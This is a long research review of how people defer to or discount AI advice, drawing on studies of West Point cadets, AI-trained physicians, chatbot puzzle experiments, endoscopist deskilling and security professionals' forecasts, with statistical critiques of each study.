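Suppose a cadet and a civilian both believe that the AI is right 70% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of their own. When the AI disagrees with a civilian who is right 52% of the time, the civilian should put the chance that the AI is right at

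(0.70 × 0.48) / (0.70 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.52) = 68%

The same calculation gives 41% for a cadet who is right 77% of the time. So the civilian should switch and the cadet should not, even though they have the same opinion of the AI.

Even though the AI was right only half the time, civilians lost little by believing it. Switching to the AI's answer in a disagreement would lower the chance of being right from 52% to 48% for a civilian with 52% accuracy, and from 77% to 23% for a cadet with 77% accuracy. Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as less prone to "cognitive distortion", but many civilians may have been sensible to defer to the AI, since they could not do the task themselves.

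The regression is the main evidence against skill as the explanation for the gap between cadets and civilians. Practice score did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice (coefficient −0.067, standard error 0.120), and the gap remained after adjusting for it. If skill explained the gap, people with higher practice scores should have followed wrong advice less often, and the adjustment should have narrowed the gap.

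However, the way the researchers counted errors could hide an effect of skill. To follow wrong advice by switching, a person must first have the right answer. Someone who starts with the wrong answer and sees the AI agree is not counted as misled, even though they finish with the wrong answer. Skilled people therefore have more opportunities to make this error, which can cancel out their greater reluctance to switch. For example, a weak performer's first answer might be right 50% of the time, and they might abandon 36% of those right answers when the AI disagrees. A strong performer might be right 90% of the time and abandon 20%. Both would follow wrong advice in 18% of the rounds where it appears, so the regression would find no difference between them.

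Practice scores are also an imprecise measure of skill, because they come from only five rounds. Someone who is right 77% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least two of the five wrong. Adjusting for the score therefore removes only part of any difference in skill, and the rest can look like an effect of being a cadet. Horowitz and Kahn, who counted all switches in a much larger sample, found that people with better practice scores switched significantly less.

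Because of the same counting problem, the published figures probably understate how much more often cadets than civilians kept their right answers. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, cadets abandoned about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. That difference is substantial, but we would expect it if cadets had good reason to be surer of their answers.

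### Effort, selection and the three-year gap

The civilians' low practice scores are surprising because the practice images were clear and there was no time limit. Many civilians may have misunderstood the instructions or made little effort. The cadets had more reason to try hard because their own course director had invited them and the task resembled work they might do as officers. Taking part was voluntary, and more than half of the invited cadets did not complete the survey. Those who did may have been unusually conscientious or interested in the subject, although Kahn and colleagues call them a representative cross-section because the course was compulsory.

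West Point may also attract people who are harder to sway. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, which uses a large longitudinal sample, found that people who are less agreeable, less anxious and less open to new experiences are more likely to enter the military. Service members were also less agreeable than civilians after leaving the military. Less agreeable people might be slower to defer to a "team member", human or machine. Some of the cadets' resistance to advice could therefore predate West Point, and some could come from military life rather than from instruction about AI.

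The groups also differ in nationality, because Kahn and colleagues compared students at an American academy with civilians from nine countries. Restricting the comparison to American civilians would remove this problem but leave a much smaller sample.

The three years between the surveys are a harder problem for the comparison, because chatbots came into mass use during that time. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison partly by arguing that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups, but that assumes the conclusion they want to test. Civilians surveyed in 2025 might have been more cautious because they had seen chatbots make mistakes, or more deferential because they had become used to accepting chatbots' answers.

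A randomised experiment could settle much of this. West Point could give a lesson on checking AI recommendations to half of a group of cadets before the aircraft task and to the other half afterwards. If the lesson works through knowledge of AI, the first half should follow the AI's wrong advice less often than the second half, but treat human advice about the same. Measuring whether they still accept correct advice would show whether the lesson improved their judgment or just made them more stubborn.

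Without such a test, the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, because the experiment did not train anyone. Horowitz told the outlet, more cautiously, that the results suggest training could be effective, and added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Serving personnel may also err by trusting AI too little. An experiment with 2,015 Israeli personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, mid- and late-career officers, and other branches.

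### What the cadets add to the familiarity curve

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' higher AI background as putting them further along the 2022 curve, towards appropriate reliance. The group difference fits that survey's raw averages, because the civilians' average score is near the peak and the cadets' is well into the range where switching had fallen.

The cadets' result does not fit the curve estimated with controls, which peaks near their average index score and so predicts that they would switch slightly more often than the civilians. The new weights in the index make little difference, because the cadets' average would still be about 0.39 with the original weights. The cadets also switched in only 14% of rounds overall, below the curve's lowest prediction.

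The individual scores do not support the idea that AI background caused the difference. AI background did not predict errors, and adjusting for the index left the gap between the groups almost unchanged. If AI background had been the cause, civilians with scores like the cadets' should have followed wrong advice less often than other civilians, and the adjustment should have narrowed the gap. A straight-line test on at most about 160 errors cannot refute the 2022 curve, but it gives no sign that a civilian who scored 0.41 was less likely to follow wrong advice than one who scored 0.25.

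## Physicians trained in AI, and what AI literacy does to reliance

The cadets had learned about AI from a few lessons within a general degree. A course devoted to working with AI should be a better test of whether such knowledge protects people from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

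Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and could also choose to read recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

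| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Top diagnosis right** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Half of the second group's cases came with correct advice, so these averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, they got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), 29 points below the first group's rate. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group probably never saw the errors. If the errors affected only the people who read them, those people's accuracy fell by about 41 points.

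That fall measures more than automation bias. The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without AI, so the fall combines the harm that wrong advice did with the help that correct advice gave. For example, a doctor who would have missed a diagnosis alone might make it with correct advice and miss it with wrong advice, even if the wrong advice never changed their mind.

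The trial also cannot show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Errors persisted after 20 hours of training, but untrained doctors might have done much worse or exactly the same. Measuring the course's effect would require four groups, trained and untrained, with and without planted errors, and many more doctors. The fall in correct top diagnoses has a margin of error of about 8 points, so adding 44 untrained doctors would give a margin of about 12 points on the difference between the trained and untrained doctors' falls. The trial could then detect a benefit from the course only if the untrained doctors' accuracy fell by around 30 points, compared with 18 for the trained doctors.

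The trial's abstract gives no results by years of experience, and groups of 22 would be too small to compare junior and senior doctors with much precision.

### Other attempts to train doctors

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 licensed physicians, but they too had all received AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements and who received an AI lecture and practice. Their accuracy rose on average after they used AI, most among those who had done worst without it. It improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. Apparently, the students could tell that the AI had changed their answers but not whether it had improved them.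 Because the study compared the same students before and after they used AI, it can show the effect of using AI but not the effect of the lecture.

One obvious way to teach critical evaluation is to have physicians check the sources that a chatbot cites. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model that cited sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported the model's answer. When the model contradicted their own answer and they found no support for its recommendation, they adopted 34% of correct recommendations and resisted 92% of incorrect ones. When they did find support, they adopted 77% of correct recommendations but resisted only 35% of incorrect ones.

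So the citations made physicians more willing to accept both kinds of advice. Answers with supporting sources may also have been more convincing in other ways, since nobody randomly assigned the physicians' ratings. But a course that teaches people to look for a citation, and not to consider whether the source fits the patient, could plausibly leave them more exposed to a wrong answer with a good reference.

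### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

Across the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in most tests that people or countries with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. By AI literacy they mean objective knowledge about AI, which is narrower than AI background because it leaves out familiarity and experience. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents had predicted that people with higher AI literacy would be more receptive. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

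The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone may feel awe that a program can predict which jokes people will find funny if they don't understand how it does so. Feeling awe is different from thinking the program is reliable. In one study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared it more, but were more interested in using it.

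In the last study, the pattern also depended on the task. Less AI-literate people had the stronger preference for AI on tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as humour or emotion, while more literate people had the stronger preference on other tasks. The work of many decision-support systems looks more like calculation than humour, so this evidence does not imply that a less literate loan officer or radar operator would be keener to use AI than a more literate one.

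The effects are modest for individuals. In the second study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and rated how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to submitting its work unchanged. Each extra correct answer lowered the rating by 0.05 points, so a student one standard deviation (3.6 questions) above average would give a rating about 0.18 points lower.

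The seven studies measured readiness to adopt AI, preference for AI over a human, and reported past use. None measured whether people followed wrong advice, and people who seldom consult a chatbot may still believe whatever it tells them when they do.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study of past use, in which 401 online participants reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link between literacy and use was weak and statistically significant only with some sets of control variables. For image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps, the odds of having used the tool fell by about a third with each standard deviation increase in literacy. The evidence is therefore weakest for the tools most relevant to deference, since people are more likely to ask writing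 assistants for advice than any of the others.

Careless answers could produce this pattern. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale has an 80% chance of reporting that they have used a tool, and also does badly on a knowledge test. Only 22% to 35% of participants reported using each of the less common tools, so a few random clickers would create a strong link between low literacy and use. They would affect the results for writing assistants much less, because about two thirds of participants had used those. An attention check at the start of the survey removed four people, which may not have been enough.

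### Who overrides a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, directly measured how often people followed wrong answers. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, also running GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

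The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, which gives a baseline that the physicians' trial lacked. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Right advice therefore raised the score by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14, which together make up the gap of nearly 40 points. Diagnosis is a very different task, but if the physicians' results divided in the same way, wrong advice did only a little over a third of the damage that the trial's comparison suggests.

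Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

Trust in AI and reasoning ability both predicted who followed the wrong answers. People one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following them compared with people of average trust, while those one standard deviation above average on a two-minute reasoning test had less than a quarter of the odds of average scorers. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers in this experiment. Reluctance to use AI is therefore a separate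 trait from resistance to its mistakes, which is a reason not to treat Tully and colleagues' results as evidence about deference.

The result for effortful thinking is clearer when all three experiments are pooled. Among the 1,372 participants, people who enjoyed such thinking more, and people who reasoned better, were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. In the second experiment, which put some participants under time pressure, reasoning ability did not predict whether people followed the chatbot. But that analysis appears to count right and wrong answers together, so it would not show whether better reasoners were following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

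The trust result requires some caution because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. People who trusted the chatbot more may have followed it more, but people who had just followed it may also have reported more trust to be consistent. Shaw and Nave did not measure AI literacy, and trust can't stand in for it because knowing more about AI could raise or lower a person's trust.

### Pay, feedback and confidence

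Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people could learn to be more careful. They randomly chose some of 450 online participants to earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and to be told immediately whether each answer was right. The rest got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed right advice** | 87.6% | 92.2% |
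| **Overrode wrong advice** | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| **Solved a puzzle without AI** | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants with the bonus and feedback accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice about 35 percentage points more often than right advice, compared with 8 points in the other group. They still followed the chatbot in 58% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong.

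This is a randomised test of practice with visible errors, but the people who got feedback were also offered a bonus. Feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable, or the bonus may have made them work harder. The last row of the table suggests that effort mattered a good deal, because the same people also did much better on a puzzle without a chatbot. Someone who has worked out the answer can recognise a wrong one without knowing anything about AI. Giving one group only the bonus and another only the feedback would separate the two explanations.

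Confidence is a separate outcome from willingness to use AI and from following its mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

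*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a paper cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), describes a disconnect between people's performance and their ability to judge it. It is unclear whether AI literacy makes this problem better or worse. Knowing how chatbots fail should make people less sure of an answer they got from one. But people who have learned to write good prompts may credit themselves for the result and become surer of it. A test would have to measure AI knowledge, actual performance and estimated performance in the same people. Self-rated literacy would be a poor substitute for a knowledge test, because people who overestimate their performance may also overestimate their knowledge.

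### Learning, habituation and lost skill

Someone who uses an AI system every day may learn where it fails, which should make their reliance more appropriate. They may also get so used to it being right that they stop checking, or lose the skill they need to check it, and either should make them miss more errors. An index that counts all use as experience cannot distinguish these effects, which may be one reason the familiarity curve in the aircraft experiment bends.

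People can learn where a system fails only if they get feedback and the system's errors follow a pattern. Shaw and Nave's participants got feedback, but the chatbot's errors were random, so they could learn only to check everything. A real system may fail mostly on certain kinds of case, such as rare diseases or poor images, and a user who learned this could check only those cases closely. Many professionals get little chance to learn this because feedback is slow or missing. A doctor, for example, may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, if at all.

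Habituation can begin after only a few cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and these sharply reduced accuracy even among very experienced radiologists.

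Some of this reliance may have been reasonable. A reader who initially considered every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely should have estimated the system's accuracy at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%, after 10 correct suggestions. Its accuracy then fell to 70% over the next 40. Since all the readers saw the same run of correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much that run added to their reliance. A second group that saw some errors among the first 10 mammograms would show this.

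The problem is harder to avoid with better systems. A system that is right 99% of the time gives its users few chances to learn what its errors look like, and they may stop expecting any. Trainers could deliberately insert errors, as Qazi and colleagues did, and reveal them afterwards.

After habituation, people can still check the machine but are less inclined to. Loss of skill is more serious, because reminding people to check does not help if they can no longer do it well. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during an examination of the bowel. The centres then switched the software on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations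 without AI from before and after the doctors began using it.

Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in 648 colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

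The study has several weaknesses as evidence of lost skill. It used existing records and had no comparison centre that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detection, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

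Workload is another possible cause. The later period also included 734 examinations with AI, for a total of 1,382, which is 74% more than in the earlier period. The same doctors were apparently much busier, and busier doctors may search less thoroughly.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to software pointing things out. Such habituation might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for cancer risk, with 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. Longer use may have different effects. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

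Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how readily they deferred to it. But if the decline is real, it also matters when the software is on, because only the doctor's own search can catch a growth the software fails to mark. Missing one is an omission error, which would not appear in a record of how often doctors overrode the software.

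## Security professionals who discount forecasts from algorithms

Domain expertise can help people judge advice, but it can also lead them to ignore advice that would have improved their answer. The claim that experts ignore algorithms relies heavily on one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which compared 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 members of the public recruited online.

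Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events. They then saw advice and answered again. Everyone received the same numbers, but some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The human source was one other person for the weight and the average forecaster in a large forecasting tournament for the events.

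The public gave more weight to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 30% or so that is typical in such experiments. The groups differed fairly widely in how much advice they took overall (a standardised effect of 0.60), but only slightly in how they responded to the algorithm label (0.23). So the professionals mainly discounted advice in general. They didn't share the public's preference for algorithms, but that doesn't mean they preferred advice from people.

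People also took less advice from both sources if they were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was. They rated their own certainty on a single question, so the rating may reflect general confidence more than knowledge of algorithms.

### Did ignoring the advice make the forecasts worse?

Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this is twice the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The professionals and the public were about equally accurate after advice attributed to people, but the public was more accurate after advice attributed to an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate.

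That conclusion depends on only three events, and the advice was not especially good.

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tesla delivers more than 80,000 battery-electric cars in 2016** | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| **A North American country, the EU or a member state imposes sanctions over cyber attacks or espionage by the end of 2016** | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| **Britain formally begins to leave the EU before July 2017** | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

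The average score is 0.68, so someone who copied the advice every time would have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The advice could still have helped people whose first forecasts were even further off. However, there were few events, and two of them were close. The sanctions came on 29 December, and if they had come three days later, the advice would have averaged 0.18. Tesla fell short by fewer than 4,000 cars. The accuracy result is therefore much weaker evidence than the result on how much advice people took.

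The experiment also didn't establish that the professionals were skilled forecasters. They reported how often they made forecasts at work, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), against 2.3 for the public. They were also older than the public, and 67 of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the public. The two groups may therefore have responded differently for reasons other than forecasting skill.

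### How much weight advice deserves

Whether a low weight is a mistake depends on how accurate the person and the advisor are. Suppose that both make errors that average out to zero and are independent of each other. The person's own error has standard deviation σₛ and the advisor's has standard deviation σₐ. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the error in their final answer is

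(1 − w)²σₛ² + w²σₐ²

This is smallest when

w = (1/σₐ²) / (1/σₛ² + 1/σₐ²)

The best weight for the advice is its share of the total precision, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10, the best weight is 0.5. Averaging the two answers halves the error variance, from 100 to 50.

Suppose the person wrongly believes that their own error has a standard deviation of 5. They will give the advice a weight of (1/100) / (1/25 + 1/100) = 0.2, and the variance of the combined estimate's error will be 68 instead of 50. The weight would be the same if they judged their own error correctly but believed the advisor's standard deviation was 20.

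| | Weight given to advice | Error variance | Lowest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both errors are 10, and the person knows it** | 0.2 would be too low; gives 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| **Both are 10, but the person thinks their own is 5** | 0.2 | 68 | 50 |
| **Both are 10, but the person thinks the advisor's is 20** | 0.2 | 68 | 50 |
| **The person's own error really is 5** | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |

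For the person in the last row, a weight of 0.2 is exactly right. If they followed the usual recommendation to average their answer with the advice, their variance would be 31, worse than the 25 they would get by ignoring the advice. The same discounting can therefore be overconfidence, unfair distrust or good judgment, and the weight of advice alone does not show which.

By this formula, a weight of 0.3 is right for someone whose typical error is about two thirds the size of the advisor's. Some security professionals may be that much more accurate than a single colleague, but fewer are likely to be that much more accurate than the average forecast in a tournament, because averaging cancels out much of the individual error.

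The public's weights were too low as well. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the advice as coming either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 participants. The best weights would be 0.5 for the single participant and almost 1 for an average of 314. People gave the single participant a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

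### Overconfidence or distrust of the machine

To find out why people underuse a machine's advice, researchers need to know how good people's own information is and how strongly they respond to it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured both in an online experiment with about 3,500 American adults. Participants estimated the probability that statements from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web before answering. The AI was GPT-4o, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true.

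In the first stage, participants who saw the AI's probabilities classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). They were more accurate than the AI when its predictions were uncertain, but would have done better to follow it when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

In the second stage, participants saw the AI's probability for some statements and only the overall share of true statements for others. Their answers without the AI showed how reliable their own information was. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to estimate how much people's own information and the AI's each influenced their answers. They estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would raise it by only 0.1. The researchers had not planned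 this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines the two sources by the same rule.

An earlier study of professional radiologists, by Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues, found the reverse. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two groups by fitting the same model to both. The model converts the person's own probability and the AI's to odds, raises each to a power that represents its weight, and multiplies the results. If the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1.

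Suppose a statement is initially as likely to be true as false. A person's own information implies a 30% chance that it is true (odds of 3 to 7), and the AI's forecast is 80% (odds of 4 to 1). Multiplying these odds gives 12 to 7, or about 63%, so the person should side with the AI. Someone using the weights estimated for either group would overrule the AI.

| | Weight on own information | Weight on the AI | Resulting probability |
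|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| **Online fact-checkers** | 1.6 | 0.8 | 44% |
| **Radiologists** | 0.87 | 0.26 | 41% |

The two groups would override the AI for different reasons. The fact-checkers would benefit from learning how often they are wrong, while the radiologists should benefit more from seeing how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. However, with one study of each kind, differences between fact-checking and reading X-rays could explain the contrast just as well.

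Security professionals don't fit the suggestion neatly, because there is good evidence that they are overconfident. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the probability that statements about international affairs were true. When they gave a probability of 90%, the statement was true 57% of the time. 96% of the officials would have been more accurate if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

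But the officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys. Overconfidence can therefore help explain why security professionals give advice too little weight, but it doesn't explain well why they gave it less weight than the public did. The officials also made quick judgments, and none of them received advice from an AI. Formal analysis may produce different errors. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident.

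### People who know how good they are

If overconfidence causes people to discount good advice, people who judge their own ability accurately should gain more from it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 people to estimate, for each of 160 photographs, the probability that the person pictured was over 21. About two thirds of the participants saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

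When working alone, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Its help raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of those who had it still did worse than if they had followed the AI's advice every time.

The researchers measured calibration, meaning how closely each person's confidence matched their accuracy, on photographs people judged without AI help. Among people of equal ability, a one-standard-deviation increase in calibration added about 1.4 points to the gain from AI. People with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, as the precision formula predicts, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong.

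Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's help but not people's calibration. People who know their limits may also be more careful or more willing to learn, so the result does not prove that improving someone's calibration would improve their use of advice. It does weaken the view that skill alone determines who should defer, because two equally skilled people can have different beliefs about their skill and use the same advice very differently.

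The better the advice, the more accuracy people lose by giving it too little weight. In the earlier example, the person's and the advisor's errors both had a standard deviation of 10. If the advisor's error falls to 5, the best weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the lowest possible variance falls from 50 to 20. Someone who still gives the advice a weight of 0.2 barely benefits, because their variance falls only from 68 to 65.

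Agarwal and colleagues make a similar projection for fact-checking. With GPT-4o, they predict 74.1% accuracy for people who see the AI's probabilities and 73.3% for the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that could search the web, they predict 83.0% for people with the AI and 86.4% for the AI alone. The projection assumes that people would respond to any given probability as they did in the experiment, but they might defer more to the newer model if they learned it was better.

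### Tutors who did no better than novices

In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained professionals discounted AI advice although they were no better at the task than novices. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first learned the standard that good praise is specific and recognises effort instead of talent. GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

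Each participant judged 20 cases without AI and 80 with it, in four displays that offered different explanations. The following rates are averages across the four displays.

| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers where the AI was right** | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| **Wrong answers where the AI was wrong** | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
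| **Correct answers overall** | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

Right advice reduced the tutors' errors by 7 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the novices, and wrong advice increased them by 18 points, compared with 26. The tutors responded to both kinds of advice about two thirds as strongly as the novices did. If their training had helped them recognise the AI's mistakes, they should have resisted wrong advice much more than right advice.

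Discounting all of the AI's advice was a poor strategy for these tutors, because the AI was right 80% of the time and they were right 70% of the time on their own. Discounting would have been a good strategy for tutors who were right 90% of the time on their own. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same habit would have put these tutors ahead of the novices.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The tutors averaged 22 years old and the novices 39, so age or attitudes to technology could explain part of the difference. The test of whether AI helped novices more than tutors was not statistically significant, although in most of the displays the two groups differed significantly in how often they followed right and wrong advice. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist decided which answers were right, so a tutor trained to a slightly different standard could have had defensible reasons for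 disagreeing with both them and the AI.

### Feeling like an expert

Some experiments classify people as experts based on their own ratings of their skill. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied AI abstention, in which a system sometimes declines to give advice. They asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. The 115 who rated their own financial skill highest counted as experts.

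One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI replied "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers then measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, where the AI always recommended something other than the person's first choice.

| Accepted the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
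|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts accepted far less advice than other participants from an AI that always gave it, but the gap shrank by more than half when the AI sometimes abstained. People's response to abstention depended on how skilled they believed they were. When the researchers used the accuracy of people's first answers instead of self-rated skill, it did not predict that response.

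Rejecting advice was not always a mistake, because each decision had two equally good options and people who had already chosen one gained nothing by switching to the other. Cases where a self-rated expert's first answer was poor give clearer evidence. Before anyone had experienced abstention, experts in the abstention group accepted advice in these cases 61% of the time, compared with 57% in the other group. Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41%. These figures come from only 182 answers, and the fall from 57% to 41% could be chance.

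If the fall is real, the precision formula cannot explain it, because participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right and so had no new evidence of either one's accuracy. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own view, and that they get a rest when the AI abstains. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 otherwise). But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of a 15-point increase in acceptance. They also measured effort after the decisions, so people who had resisted more advice may have remembered the task as harder.

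### Private information, accountability and professional identity

Security professionals may also discount advice because they have information the advisor lacks. An official who knew that the US government was preparing sanctions in late 2016 would have been right to ignore a forecast that put the chance of sanctions at 12%. Even without secret information, an expert may already have considered everything the advice is based on. If the expert's error has a standard deviation of 5 and the advisor's has one of 10, the best weight for the advice is 0.2 when the errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both rely on the same news reports, the best weight falls to zero, because the advice repeats the expert's mistakes and adds others.

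If private information explained why the professionals discounted the advice, they should have discounted advice about sanctions more than advice about a stranger's weight. The main analysis by Logg and colleagues pools all four questions, so it does not test this. The professionals should also have been more accurate than the public, and they were not.

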